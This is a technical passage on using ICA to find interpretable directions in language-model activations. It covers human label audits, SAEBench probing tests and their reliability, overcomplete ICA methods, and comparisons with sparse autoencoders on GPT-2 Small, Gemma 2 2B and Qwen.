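The component for "after" in GPT-2 Small has an ERF of 1.0, so the word alone is enough to activate it. A component for video-game talk in layer 10 has an ERF of 3.2, and one for repeated section headers in layer 8 has an ERF of 7.7. Early layers mostly have components with short ERFs, and later layers have more components that depend on several words. The longest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

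Components with high kurtosis tend to have short ERFs. The rank correlation between the two ranges from −0.41 to −0.50 across the three models, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Liu and Han see this as a possible reason why high-kurtosis directions are easier to describe, since the reader can see the triggering word or short phrase in the top examples. Their audit fits this explanation, as seven of the eight components without a label have an ERF of at least 4.6. But eleven Gemma components with ERFs in that range received high-confidence labels, so a long ERF doesn't make a component unreadable.

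Part of the correlation may come from the definition of ERF. A component from Gemma's embedding matrix, which has an excess kurtosis of 0.2, has an ERF of 1.7. An embedding depends only on the token, so context can't change the component's score and the ERF should be exactly 1. The most likely explanation is that in about 7% of its examples the component isn't among the 15 strongest even with the full text, and these examples are assigned an ERF of 11. Components with low kurtosis rarely have extreme scores, so others outrank them more easily. Some of them may therefore have a long ERF without depending on context. Excluding examples in which the component isn't in the top 15 even with the full text would remove this effect.

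### The human audit

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, including its embedding matrix. For each component, an annotator looked at the text around the highest scores and proposed a label for the side with the strongest example. The annotator then tested the label by writing sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that shouldn't, and revised it until it matched the results.

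Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. If these samples are representative, between about 79% and 90% of all components would receive a high-confidence label (a 95% interval). The three models had similar numbers of high-confidence labels, with 44 for GPT-2 Small, 43 for Gemma 2 2B and 40 for Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

A second expert then examined the 127 high-confidence labels, wrote new test sentences and rated the support for each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. Many labels became more specific. For instance, "Scientific research, Citation" became the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

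The component for "after" shows how such a test works. Its label would fit a component for the word itself, but also one for events that follow each other in time. Liu and Han tried four sentences:

| Sentence | Score at the tested word | Rank among components |
|---|---|---|
| I went outside to play **after** I finished my homework. | −22.4 | 1 |
| The puppy ran **after** the ball. | −22.7 | 1 |
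| I went outside to play **when** I finished my homework. | −1.0 | 18 |
| The puppy ran **through** the ball. | +1.5 | 21 |

In the second sentence, "after" describes a chase instead of an order in time, yet the score barely changes. In the third, "when" still relates two events in time, but the score drops to almost zero. The component therefore responds to the word "after" rather than the temporal meaning, so the second expert changed the label from "After" to "after token".

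Liu and Han classified 54 of the 150 audited components as responding mainly to particular words and another 11 as responding to surface form, such as a first letter. In GPT-2 Small, 23 of the 50 are word components. A program that looks up tokens in a list could detect what most of these components respond to without using the model's activations. The components are still useful for checking an ICA fit, because anyone can tell whether their labels are correct, but they reveal little about how the model processes text.

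Other components depend on more than the current word. The video-game component scores +21.5 on a sentence about a dragon, a jungler and saving one's "ult", but only +0.2 on a sentence about leaving before dinner that has nearly the same grammar. A component in Gemma's layer 13 responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives just introduced.

Liu and Han's audit didn't include a blind comparison with random directions, principal components or SAE entries, so we don't know how many of those would also have received confident labels. This matters because automated tests can give random directions fairly high scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold so that it had about as many active entries as a trained SAE. On an automated test of how well descriptions predict activity, the random SAE scored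 0.69 and the trained one 0.79.

The second expert's review is not fully independent either, because the expert saw the first label before writing the test sentences. It is still good evidence that the labels predict the components' scores on new text, but it can't show whether ICA components are easier to label than other directions. The 2023 comparison remains useful for that question despite its older fits, because it scored ICA and random directions in the same way.

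A label can also fit the highest scores but not the lower ones. The annotator checked middling and near-zero scores only when the pattern was unclear. When the label is a particular word, it would be easy to test by running a few million tokens through the model and counting how often a high score occurs without the word and how often the word occurs without a high score.

### Labels in running text

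Liu and Han also applied their labels to a passage with four uses of the word "bank", two about money and two about a river, and listed the five strongest components at each use. In GPT-2's embedding matrix, the four lists are identical because the word is the same. In later layers, the first river use has components for water, places and body movement, while the financial uses have components for finance, organisations and investment.

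For the second river "bank", the strongest components in layer 10 include "Department" and "Investment", which suggest a financial bank. The passage mentions counters and vaults just before this word and makes clear only afterwards that this bank is made of earth. The activation at "bank" can't reflect those later words, so anyone labelling components has to ignore the text to the right of the token.

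Tracking a component's score across a sentence can prevent labels that are too narrow. Component 67 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small scores highly at "bank" in a sentence about withdrawing money, and also near "deposit", "check" and "cash". It stays close to zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. Someone who looked only at the score for "bank" might have labelled the component "bank".

These examples make the components easier to understand, but Liu and Han chose them as illustrations. Unlike the random audit, they don't show how often the lists of strongest components make sense.

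### Sparse probing

A component may have a clear label and still be a poor way to find information in an activation. Liu and Han checked for this with two tests from *SAEBench*, a suite designed for SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled it because researchers mostly judged SAEs by measures whose practical relevance was unclear.

The first test, sparse probing, measures how much information about a category a few features contain. One of its datasets consists of news articles sorted by topic. For the topic "World", the test works as follows:

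1. Run the model on each article and record every feature's value at each token.
2. Average the values over the article, so that each feature has one value per article.
3. Rank the features by how much their averages differ between "World" articles and the rest of the training set.
4. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, on only the top k features.
5. Measure its accuracy on new articles.

SAE features are never negative, so Liu and Han split each ICA component into two features, one for its positive scores and one for its negative scores. They averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers per model.

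ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models. It consistently outperformed PCA and ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it also outperformed smaller dictionaries taken from Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that their first entries work as a dictionary on their own. Liu and Han plot the accuracies without listing the values, so the exact differences are hard to state.

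The comparison with PCA is the clearest evidence that ICA's search for a rotation is worthwhile. At full width, a linear map can convert PCA scores into ICA scores and back, so a linear probe given all the signed scores could do equally well with either. ICA does better at small k because it concentrates the relevant information in fewer components.

Matching an SAE on this test is a modest result, because even an SAE with random weights scores well. In a reduced version with three datasets and k = 5, Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.858 for a trained Gemma SAE and 0.744 for one with random weights, so training added only 0.114. Liu and Han's baselines don't include random directions, which would show how much of ICA's accuracy comes from the choice of directions.

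Large dictionaries may also do worse when k is small. In Chanin's tests, average accuracy with one feature was 0.756 for a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 entries and 0.722 for one with about 65,000. A larger dictionary can divide a broad topic among many narrow entries, none of which identifies the whole topic. A compact set of ICA components would divide topics this way less often. But small size alone can't explain ICA's result, because the small Matryoshka dictionaries didn't match it.

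SAEs are not a particularly strong standard for this task either. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, probes on SAE features don't consistently beat ordinary baselines under difficult conditions. Someone who has labelled examples and only wants to detect a known topic can train a probe on the raw activations.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Sparse probing uses only the reading map. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE, which ruins it for editing, and its probing accuracy stayed the same. The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), also involves the writing map:

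1. Train one probe for each class, such as each news topic.
2. For a target class, find the N features most associated with it.
3. Set these features to zero and rebuild the activations.
4. Measure how much accuracy each probe loses.
5. Subtract the average loss of the other probes from the loss of the target probe, and average the result over all target classes.

If the "World" probe falls from 90% to 70% accuracy and the other probes lose 2 percentage points on average, the score for "World" is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. A high score means a few features carry the information about one class and little about the others.

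In all three models, ICA scored higher than public SAEs when N was small or moderate. Removing a few ICA features harmed the target probe substantially and the other probes only slightly. At large N, where the edit removes much of the ICA basis, the SAEs scored about as well as ICA and sometimes better.

Chanin's measurements for public SAEs give a sense of scale. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five runs that differ only in the random seed.

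| Features removed (N) | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 ± 0.002 | 0.009 ± 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.037 ± 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.088 ± 0.006 | 0.138 ± 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.147 ± 0.009 | 0.220 ± 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.337 ± 0.009 | 0.400 ± 0.006 |

At N = 10, removing SAE features barely affects the target probe, so ICA doesn't need a large effect to do better. The SAE scores rise steadily up to N = 500, which suggests that information about each class is spread over hundreds of narrow features. ICA may therefore lead at small N mainly because its components are broader. Broader components are useful for removing a topic with a few edits, but they would be a drawback for removing one narrow fact.

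### Doubts about the second test

Chanin, one of the researchers behind SAEBench, recommends against using TPP to evaluate SAEs, partly because it is noisy. By his rule, two single runs have to differ by about 3.9 standard deviations before the difference is reliable. At N = 10, that threshold is 0.059 for the Gemma SAE, which is more than the SAE's score, but only 0.012 for GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han averaged over layers and two datasets, which should reduce the noise somewhat.

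A second problem is that an SAE's TPP score can fall as the SAE improves. When N was 50 or more, the score fell during training for every SAE Chanin tested.

He also tested TPP on artificial activations, for which he knew the true features. He trained 35 SAEs and compared their TPP scores with how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. At N = 10, the rank correlation was −0.03, so TPP scores didn't indicate which SAEs had found the features. The correlation rose to 0.46 at N = 100 and 0.60 at N = 500. But the correlations were even higher, at 0.75 and 0.71, when the classes depended on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned. TPP therefore seems to partly measure something other than the quality of the features.

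This weakens the ICA result most at small N, where ICA has its clearest lead and where TPP tracked the true features least well. The result still has some value, because the Gemma SAE with random weights scored only 0.002 at N = 10, compared with 0.046 for the trained one in the same reduced set-up. The ICA result supports the narrow claim that removing a few ICA components selectively affects the target probe, but it doesn't show that those components match the model's features better than SAE entries do. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and say they use TPP as a diagnostic alongside their other evidence, not as a standalone measure of quality.

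Sparse probing did better in the same audit. On artificial classes that combined features the SAEs could learn with ones they couldn't, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the SAEs matched the true features. But nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on the easiest classes, so the test can't distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones. Chanin found that the most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. Its standard deviation between runs was about 0.001 for the GPT-2 SAE, so it could detect small differences between ICA and SAEs. The audit covered only SAEs, so these correlations may not hold exactly for ICA.

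TPP also measures how an edit affects probes, which are classifiers that researchers train, rather than the model's own predictions. Another SAEBench test, RAVEL, comes closer to what someone editing a model would want to know. It measures whether editing features can change the model's answer about one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its answer about another, such as the city's language. The Gemma SAE with about 16,000 entries had a combined score of 0.696, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between runs. In a separate check, shuffling its decoder directions lowered the score to 0.29, so the test depends on those directions being accurate. SAEBench already supports RAVEL for Gemma 2 2B, and Liu and Han's wrapper for ICA can rebuild edited activations, so running RAVEL on the ICA components of layer 12 would be a natural next experiment.

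## Finding more components than dimensions

FastICA can't return more than d components because it keeps the rows of W perpendicular, and a d-dimensional space has only d perpendicular directions. With more than d rows, the step that makes them perpendicular, W ← (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W, also fails because some eigenvalues of WWᵀ are zero, and zero has no inverse square root.

*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the shape of the mixing matrix. When the number of sources k is larger than d, one can still whiten the data, and the whitened mixing matrix KA still satisfies (KA)(KA)ᵀ = I, so its d rows are perpendicular. But KA has more columns than rows, so its k columns, which are the directions of the sources, can't all be perpendicular, and no rotation can undo the mixing.

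### Three sources in a plane

The earlier example of three sparse sources 120 degrees apart in a plane shows what ordinary ICA does instead. It fits one component to source 1 and another to the difference between sources 2 and 3. If each source is zero on 99% of tokens and otherwise +10 or −10, a single source at +10 gives these scores (calculated):

| Active source | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
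| 1 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | −4.1 | −7.1 |

Labeling component 1 from its top examples would correctly identify source 1, but the component also responds at half strength to two unrelated sources. Setting its score to zero would remove source 1 and a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two.

Nearly all the non-zero points still lie on three distinct lines, so a method without the perpendicularity constraint could find all three directions.

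### What the data still determine

Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, gave separate conditions for identifying the mixing matrix and for recovering the sources. When there are no more sources than dimensions, identifying the mixing matrix is enough to recover the sources, because inverting it gives them. If sources outnumber dimensions, the mixing matrix may still be identifiable, but no linear map recovers the sources.

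Wang and Seigal (2024) show in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the mixing matrix is identifiable for any number of sources if the sources are independent, none is Gaussian, and no two of their directions lie on the same line. Two features that point in opposite directions share a line, so ICA treats them as one signed source. Labelling the two sides of a component separately can distinguish them, which allows a full-width fit to describe up to 2d patterns.

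Gaussian sources don't affect whether the non-Gaussian directions can be identified, but their own directions can be ambiguous. Unlike in ordinary ICA, this can happen even with a single Gaussian source. In one of Wang and Seigal's examples, three sources in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the third source is Gaussian. A different set of sources, with the Gaussian one along (1, 2), produces exactly the same data because the first source gains Gaussian variation and the second loses some, which offsets the change in direction.

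This ambiguity should be rare in wide layers. Wang and Seigal show that, for almost every mixing matrix, the direction of a single Gaussian source is identifiable if there are at most d(d − 1)/2 sources. This limit is 294,528 for GPT-2 Small and about 2.7 million for Gemma 2 2B. Two or more Gaussian sources remain unidentifiable, as in ordinary ICA.

Knowing all the directions isn't enough to determine the scores. In the plane example, three sources that are all at +10 cancel, so they produce the same activation as three sources at zero. Choosing between these two sets of scores requires a further assumption, such as that few sources are active at once. An overcomplete method (one that fits more components than dimensions) therefore needs a nonlinear step to find the scores for each activation.

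### Fourth-order tensors

One family of methods uses the fourth-order cumulant, which extends excess kurtosis from single directions to all combinations of four coordinates. For independent sources of variance 1, its entries are

C(p, q, r, s) = Σⱼ κⱼ aₚⱼ a_qⱼ aᵣⱼ aₛⱼ,

where κⱼ is the excess kurtosis of source j and aₚⱼ is coordinate p of its direction. Unlike the covariance matrix, this table usually allows only one set of directions, even with more sources than dimensions, so one can recover them by splitting the table into its k terms.

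The table has d⁴ entries, the same number as each matrix in Auddy and Yuan's method. At d = 768, that is 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries. The order of the four coordinates doesn't matter, so only about one entry in 24 is distinct. Storing the distinct entries in single precision takes 58 gigabytes for GPT-2 Small and 4.7 terabytes for Gemma 2 2B, so computing the table is possible for a small model.

Splitting it is much harder. Podosinnikova and colleagues found that FOOBI, an established algorithm, works well on small problems, but it needs memory on the order of d⁴k². For GPT-2 Small, with twice as many sources as dimensions, that is more than three million terabytes.

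Kurtosis-based FastICA can avoid storing the table, because its average E[z(wᵀz)³] is equivalent to multiplying the table by w three times. One could therefore run the one-unit version from many random starts, without forcing the results to be perpendicular, and group the directions that recur. This fails in the plane example, where every direction has the same kurtosis. It could work for features along random directions in a wide layer, since each feature's direction is still a peak in kurtosis. But superposition makes these peaks low. By the earlier estimate, finding a feature diluted to an excess kurtosis of 2.5 would take over a billion activations. This is the main obstacle, and running more starts doesn't reduce the number needed.

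### A semidefinite program

Podosinnikova and colleagues developed an algorithm, OverICA, that uses d × d matrices instead of the fourth-order table. It first picks a vector t, weights each activation by exp(tᵀx), and computes the covariance of the weighted data. Under the ICA model, the result is

C(t) = Σⱼ ωⱼ(t) · aⱼaⱼᵀ.

Changing t changes the weights ωⱼ but not the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ. With enough choices of t, the resulting weighted sums span the same space as the k matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ.

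The second step searches that space for the individual matrices. It solves

maximise ⟨G, B⟩, with B in the space, trace(B) = 1 and no negative eigenvalues,

where G is a random matrix and ⟨G, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem without misleading local optima. Its solution is often one of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, whose leading eigenvector is the direction of source j. Repeating the search with other choices of G finds other sources.

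Experiments with up to 50 dimensions suggest that the method works for up to about d²/4 sources, or 147,456 at d = 768. The proof by Podosinnikova and colleagues covers fewer sources, up to about 2d·ln(d), or roughly 10,200 at that width. It assumes random directions and a perfectly estimated space, and it covers finding only one direction.

This method needs less memory than tensor methods. One timing test used ten times as many vectors t as sources. At that ratio, with twice as many sources as dimensions, the matrices would take up 36 gigabytes for a layer of GPT-2 Small and about a terabyte for a layer of Gemma 2 2B. Computing them from a million activations, at the GPU speed assumed earlier, would take roughly eight minutes for GPT-2 Small and three and a half hours for Gemma 2 2B.

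Their largest test on real data had only 49 dimensions. They estimated 150 directions from 6.76 million small image patches in about two hours on a laptop, and left estimating the scores to other methods. The test used about 2,800d² samples, where d is the number of dimensions, compared with 1.7d² in Liu and Han's fits of GPT-2 Small.

The exponential weights could also work poorly on heavy-tailed activations. If a source is zero 99% of the time and otherwise ±10, and t has length 1 and points along this source, the 0.5% of tokens at +10 receive about 99% of the total weight. A shorter t avoids this, but then C(t) barely differs from the ordinary covariance, and sampling error can hide the difference. Liu and Han list overcomplete ICA as a next step, and heavy tails would be a good first test.

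### Reconstruction ICA

Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, keep ICA's objective but replace the requirement that rows be perpendicular with a penalty. Their method, reconstruction ICA, minimises

λ · mean‖WᵀWz − z‖² + mean Σⱼ log cosh(wⱼᵀz).

Wz gives the scores, and multiplying them by Wᵀ should rebuild the activation. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The second term favours scores that are usually near zero and occasionally large.

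On whitened data, the reconstruction error equals ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. If W has at most d rows, a very large λ forces those rows to be perpendicular, and the method becomes ordinary ICA. If W has more than d rows, they can't all be perpendicular, but WᵀW can still equal I, which makes the reconstruction perfect.

The method is fast because standard optimisers can minimise this loss directly. Le and colleagues learned six times as many features as dimensions from 20,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels in about an hour, while an earlier form of overcomplete ICA took two days. For a layer of activations, the computation per pass grows with n·k·d, so tens of thousands of components are feasible.

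Whether the components match the sources is less certain. Perfect reconstruction needs only d useful rows, so the others can shrink to zero, and Le and colleagues add a constraint on row lengths to prevent this. The plane example shows why they need it. Among solutions with perfect reconstruction, the average log-cosh penalty when one source is active is as follows (calculated):

| Rows of W | Penalty |
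|---|---|
| Three equal rows along the sources | 11.3 |
| Three equal rows halfway between the sources | 10.2 |
| The two ordinary ICA rows and one zero row | 9.0 |

The correct solution has the highest penalty of the three. Forcing equal row lengths rules out the zero row, but the loss is still lower for directions halfway between the sources than for the correct solution.

Three sources in a plane are an extreme case, since each overlaps strongly with the other two. With 1,536 sources at random angles in 768 dimensions, the penalty when a single source is active is about 17 for rows along the sources and 25 for rows in random directions, so the loss now favours the right answer. But about three quarters of the 17 comes from components whose sources are inactive, because they still get small scores that a linear reading map can't remove.

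Le and colleagues' features did well on image and video classification, but this doesn't show whether they match hidden sources. Podosinnikova and colleagues left the method out of their recovery tests because it estimates reading directions, which can't simply be inverted to get the mixing matrix when there are more sources than dimensions.

### Adding a threshold

An SAE removes the small scores with a threshold. In the standard form, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses, the scores are

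f = ReLU(W_enc x + b),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b holds one offset per entry. A negative offset means that an entry becomes active only when its projection is large enough. Training minimises

mean‖W_dec f − x‖² + α · mean Σⱼ fⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. (Many SAEs also add a constant vector to the reconstruction.) The two losses compare as follows:

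| | Reconstruction ICA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Wz, signed and rarely exactly zero | ReLU(W_enc x + b), never negative and mostly zero |
| Map back to activations | Wᵀ | W_dec, often learned separately |
| Error term | Squared error, multiplied by λ | Squared error |
| Sparsity term | Log-cosh of each score | Size of each score, multiplied by α |

λ and α play the same role, since only the balance between the error and the sparsity term matters. The sparsity terms are also similar for large scores, where log cosh u is close to |u| − 0.69. Near zero they differ, because log-cosh flattens out while the SAE's penalty keeps pushing small scores down to exactly zero. Le and colleagues show that the two methods become identical if the autoencoder uses Wᵀ as its decoder, has no threshold or offsets, and uses log-cosh as its penalty.

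The threshold solves the plane example when features are either absent or present with strength 10. If only feature 1 is present, the projections onto the three directions are 10, −5 and −5. ReLU removes the two negative values, so the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly from one active entry.

In an early test on artificial data, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, found that SAEs can recover such features in higher dimensions too. They generated twice as many features as dimensions, made some features more common than others, and let them occur together. An SAE nearly recovered the true directions when its dictionary had one to eight times as many entries as there were features. The sparsity penalty also had to lie within a range spanning almost a factor of ten, and larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data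 well without finding the features, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that an SAE has found them.

### Is an SAE just ICA with noise?

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, write that one can understand SAEs as ICA with an added noise model, fitted by gradient descent. To see where this comes from, suppose that

x = As + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate, and each source has a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|s|/b). The negative log probability of an activation together with its sources is then, apart from a constant,

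‖x − As‖² / (2σ²) + Σⱼ |sⱼ| / b.

The noise gives the squared error, and the assumption about the sources gives the sparsity penalty. Sparse coding finds the s that minimises the sum of these two terms for each activation while also adjusting A, so the comparison with ICA is accurate for this method.

An SAE only approximates sparse coding, because it computes all scores in a single step instead of solving a minimisation problem for each activation. If features 1 and 2 in the plane example are both present at strength 10, the activation's projection onto each is 5, so the SAE gives each a score of half its true strength. Sparse coding restricted to non-negative scores would give scores close to 10 for both.

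The noise assumption also makes SAEs sensitive to the scale of the data. Because the noise is assumed equal in every coordinate, an error along a high-variance axis counts as much as an equally large error along a low-variance one, so an SAE can ignore the low-variance axes with little increase in reconstruction error. ICA doesn't depend on scale in this way, and whitening the data before training an SAE, as Sarawatula and Klindt did, brings the two methods closer.

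Some SAEs depart further from the ICA model. Lawson and colleagues use SAEs that keep a fixed number of entries, often 32, active at each token. If one more entry becomes active, another has to switch off, so the entries can't be independent.

The noise model also doesn't explain how an SAE can represent more features than an activation has dimensions. The larger dictionary and the threshold make this possible, while noise allows the SAE to leave part of an activation unexplained.

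Theoretical work on SAEs often keeps ICA's independence assumption. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models features as independent, identically distributed and usually zero. It defines full recovery as finding every feature, regardless of order and ignoring unused entries. Features in language occur together and differ widely in frequency, so results under this model may not apply to them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that an SAE can still produce a reconstruction when its assumptions fail.

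### How far ICA and SAE directions agree

Liu and Han measured the agreement by comparing each ICA component's writing direction with every decoder direction of a public SAE for the same layer. For each component, they recorded the highest absolute cosine similarity. At every depth in all three models, most components had a moderate best match. The table gives the lowest, median and highest values for the components in their random audit.

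| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The components with the lowest values match the SAE no better than chance, so they have no single counterpart in it. The formula used earlier to compare two fits gives a chance level of about 0.17 for the best match between a fixed direction and 32,768 random ones at d = 768. The GPT-2 SAE probably has that many entries, since one entry in the comparison is numbered 29,658. For 16,384 entries at d = 2,304, the chance level is about 0.10.

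For writing directions, the chance level depends on the layer's effective dimension instead of d, so the medians may not be as far above chance as they look. If the effective dimension were about 115, chance alone would give a median of 0.44 for GPT-2 Small. A fair baseline would replace W with a random rotation, compute the writing directions as before, and match them to the same SAE. Liu and Han's comparison doesn't include this baseline, so the cosines alone don't establish how much the two methods agree.

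Their check on activity is more convincing. For each of the nine components in the table, they checked whether the matching SAE entry was active at the component's top example. The three entries with the lowest cosines were inactive, and the other six were active. The component for "after" in GPT-2 Small has a cosine of only 0.44 with its match, but that entry was the most active in the SAE at that token. The lowest-ranked of the six was 33rd, in Gemma 2 2B, where a typical entry is active on fewer than 1% of tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, but nine tokens are a small sample. Correlating the scores over many tokens would be a better test.

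Similar directions don't guarantee similar activity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tested SAEs on features known in advance, found that a dictionary entry that never activates for a feature can still steer that feature precisely.

Moderate cosines would also result if one ICA component combined several SAE entries. An equal mixture of five perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. An example from GPT-2 Small fits this explanation. In the sentence about withdrawing money from a bank, ICA components responded across several related words, while most SAE entries responded to one word or a short phrase. Part of this difference arises because an SAE's threshold removes weak responses.

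Comparing matched pairs can also expose poor labels. A Gemma component that Liu and Han labelled as a female-centred narrative has a cosine of 0.73 with an SAE entry that a public database describes as "positive affirmations and encouragement". When they tested the entry on three sentences, its activity was 99.5 for a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77.0 for a man with the same interests, and 40.75 for a man who likes cars, football and video games. These differences cast doubt on the public label. But changing the interests had a larger effect than changing the gender, so Liu and Han's label may be too narrow.

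### The cost of a larger dictionary

Training one SAE takes far less compute than Gemma Scope's reported total, which is more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute but covers hundreds of SAEs. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, training one SAE with 16,384 entries on 4 billion activations from Gemma 2 2B would take about 25 hours, not counting the time to run the model. FastICA on a million activations from the same layer would take about four minutes, roughly 1/370 of the time.

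Much of this difference comes from the amount of data. By the rule of thumb from EEG, ICA on a full-width Gemma layer would need at least 106 million activations. FastICA would then take about seven hours, which is still less than training the SAE takes, but by a much smaller factor. Repeating the fit to check which components reappear would narrow the gap further.

Training SAEs for smaller models takes moderate resources. Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs that each covered every layer of a model. Most took 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer GPU, and the largest took up to three days on a data-centre GPU. Users don't need to train an SAE for a layer that already has a public one, so ICA's advantage is largest for new models, unusual layers and specialised text, where no SAE exists yet.

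*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a larger dictionary supplies more candidate directions but doesn't establish that the model uses them. The candidates depend on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and, as Paulo and Belrose found, the random seed. Overcomplete ICA has a unique answer in theory if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, but methods that directly seek it are hard to apply at a language model's width. SAEs work at that width, but they aren't guaranteed to find that answer.
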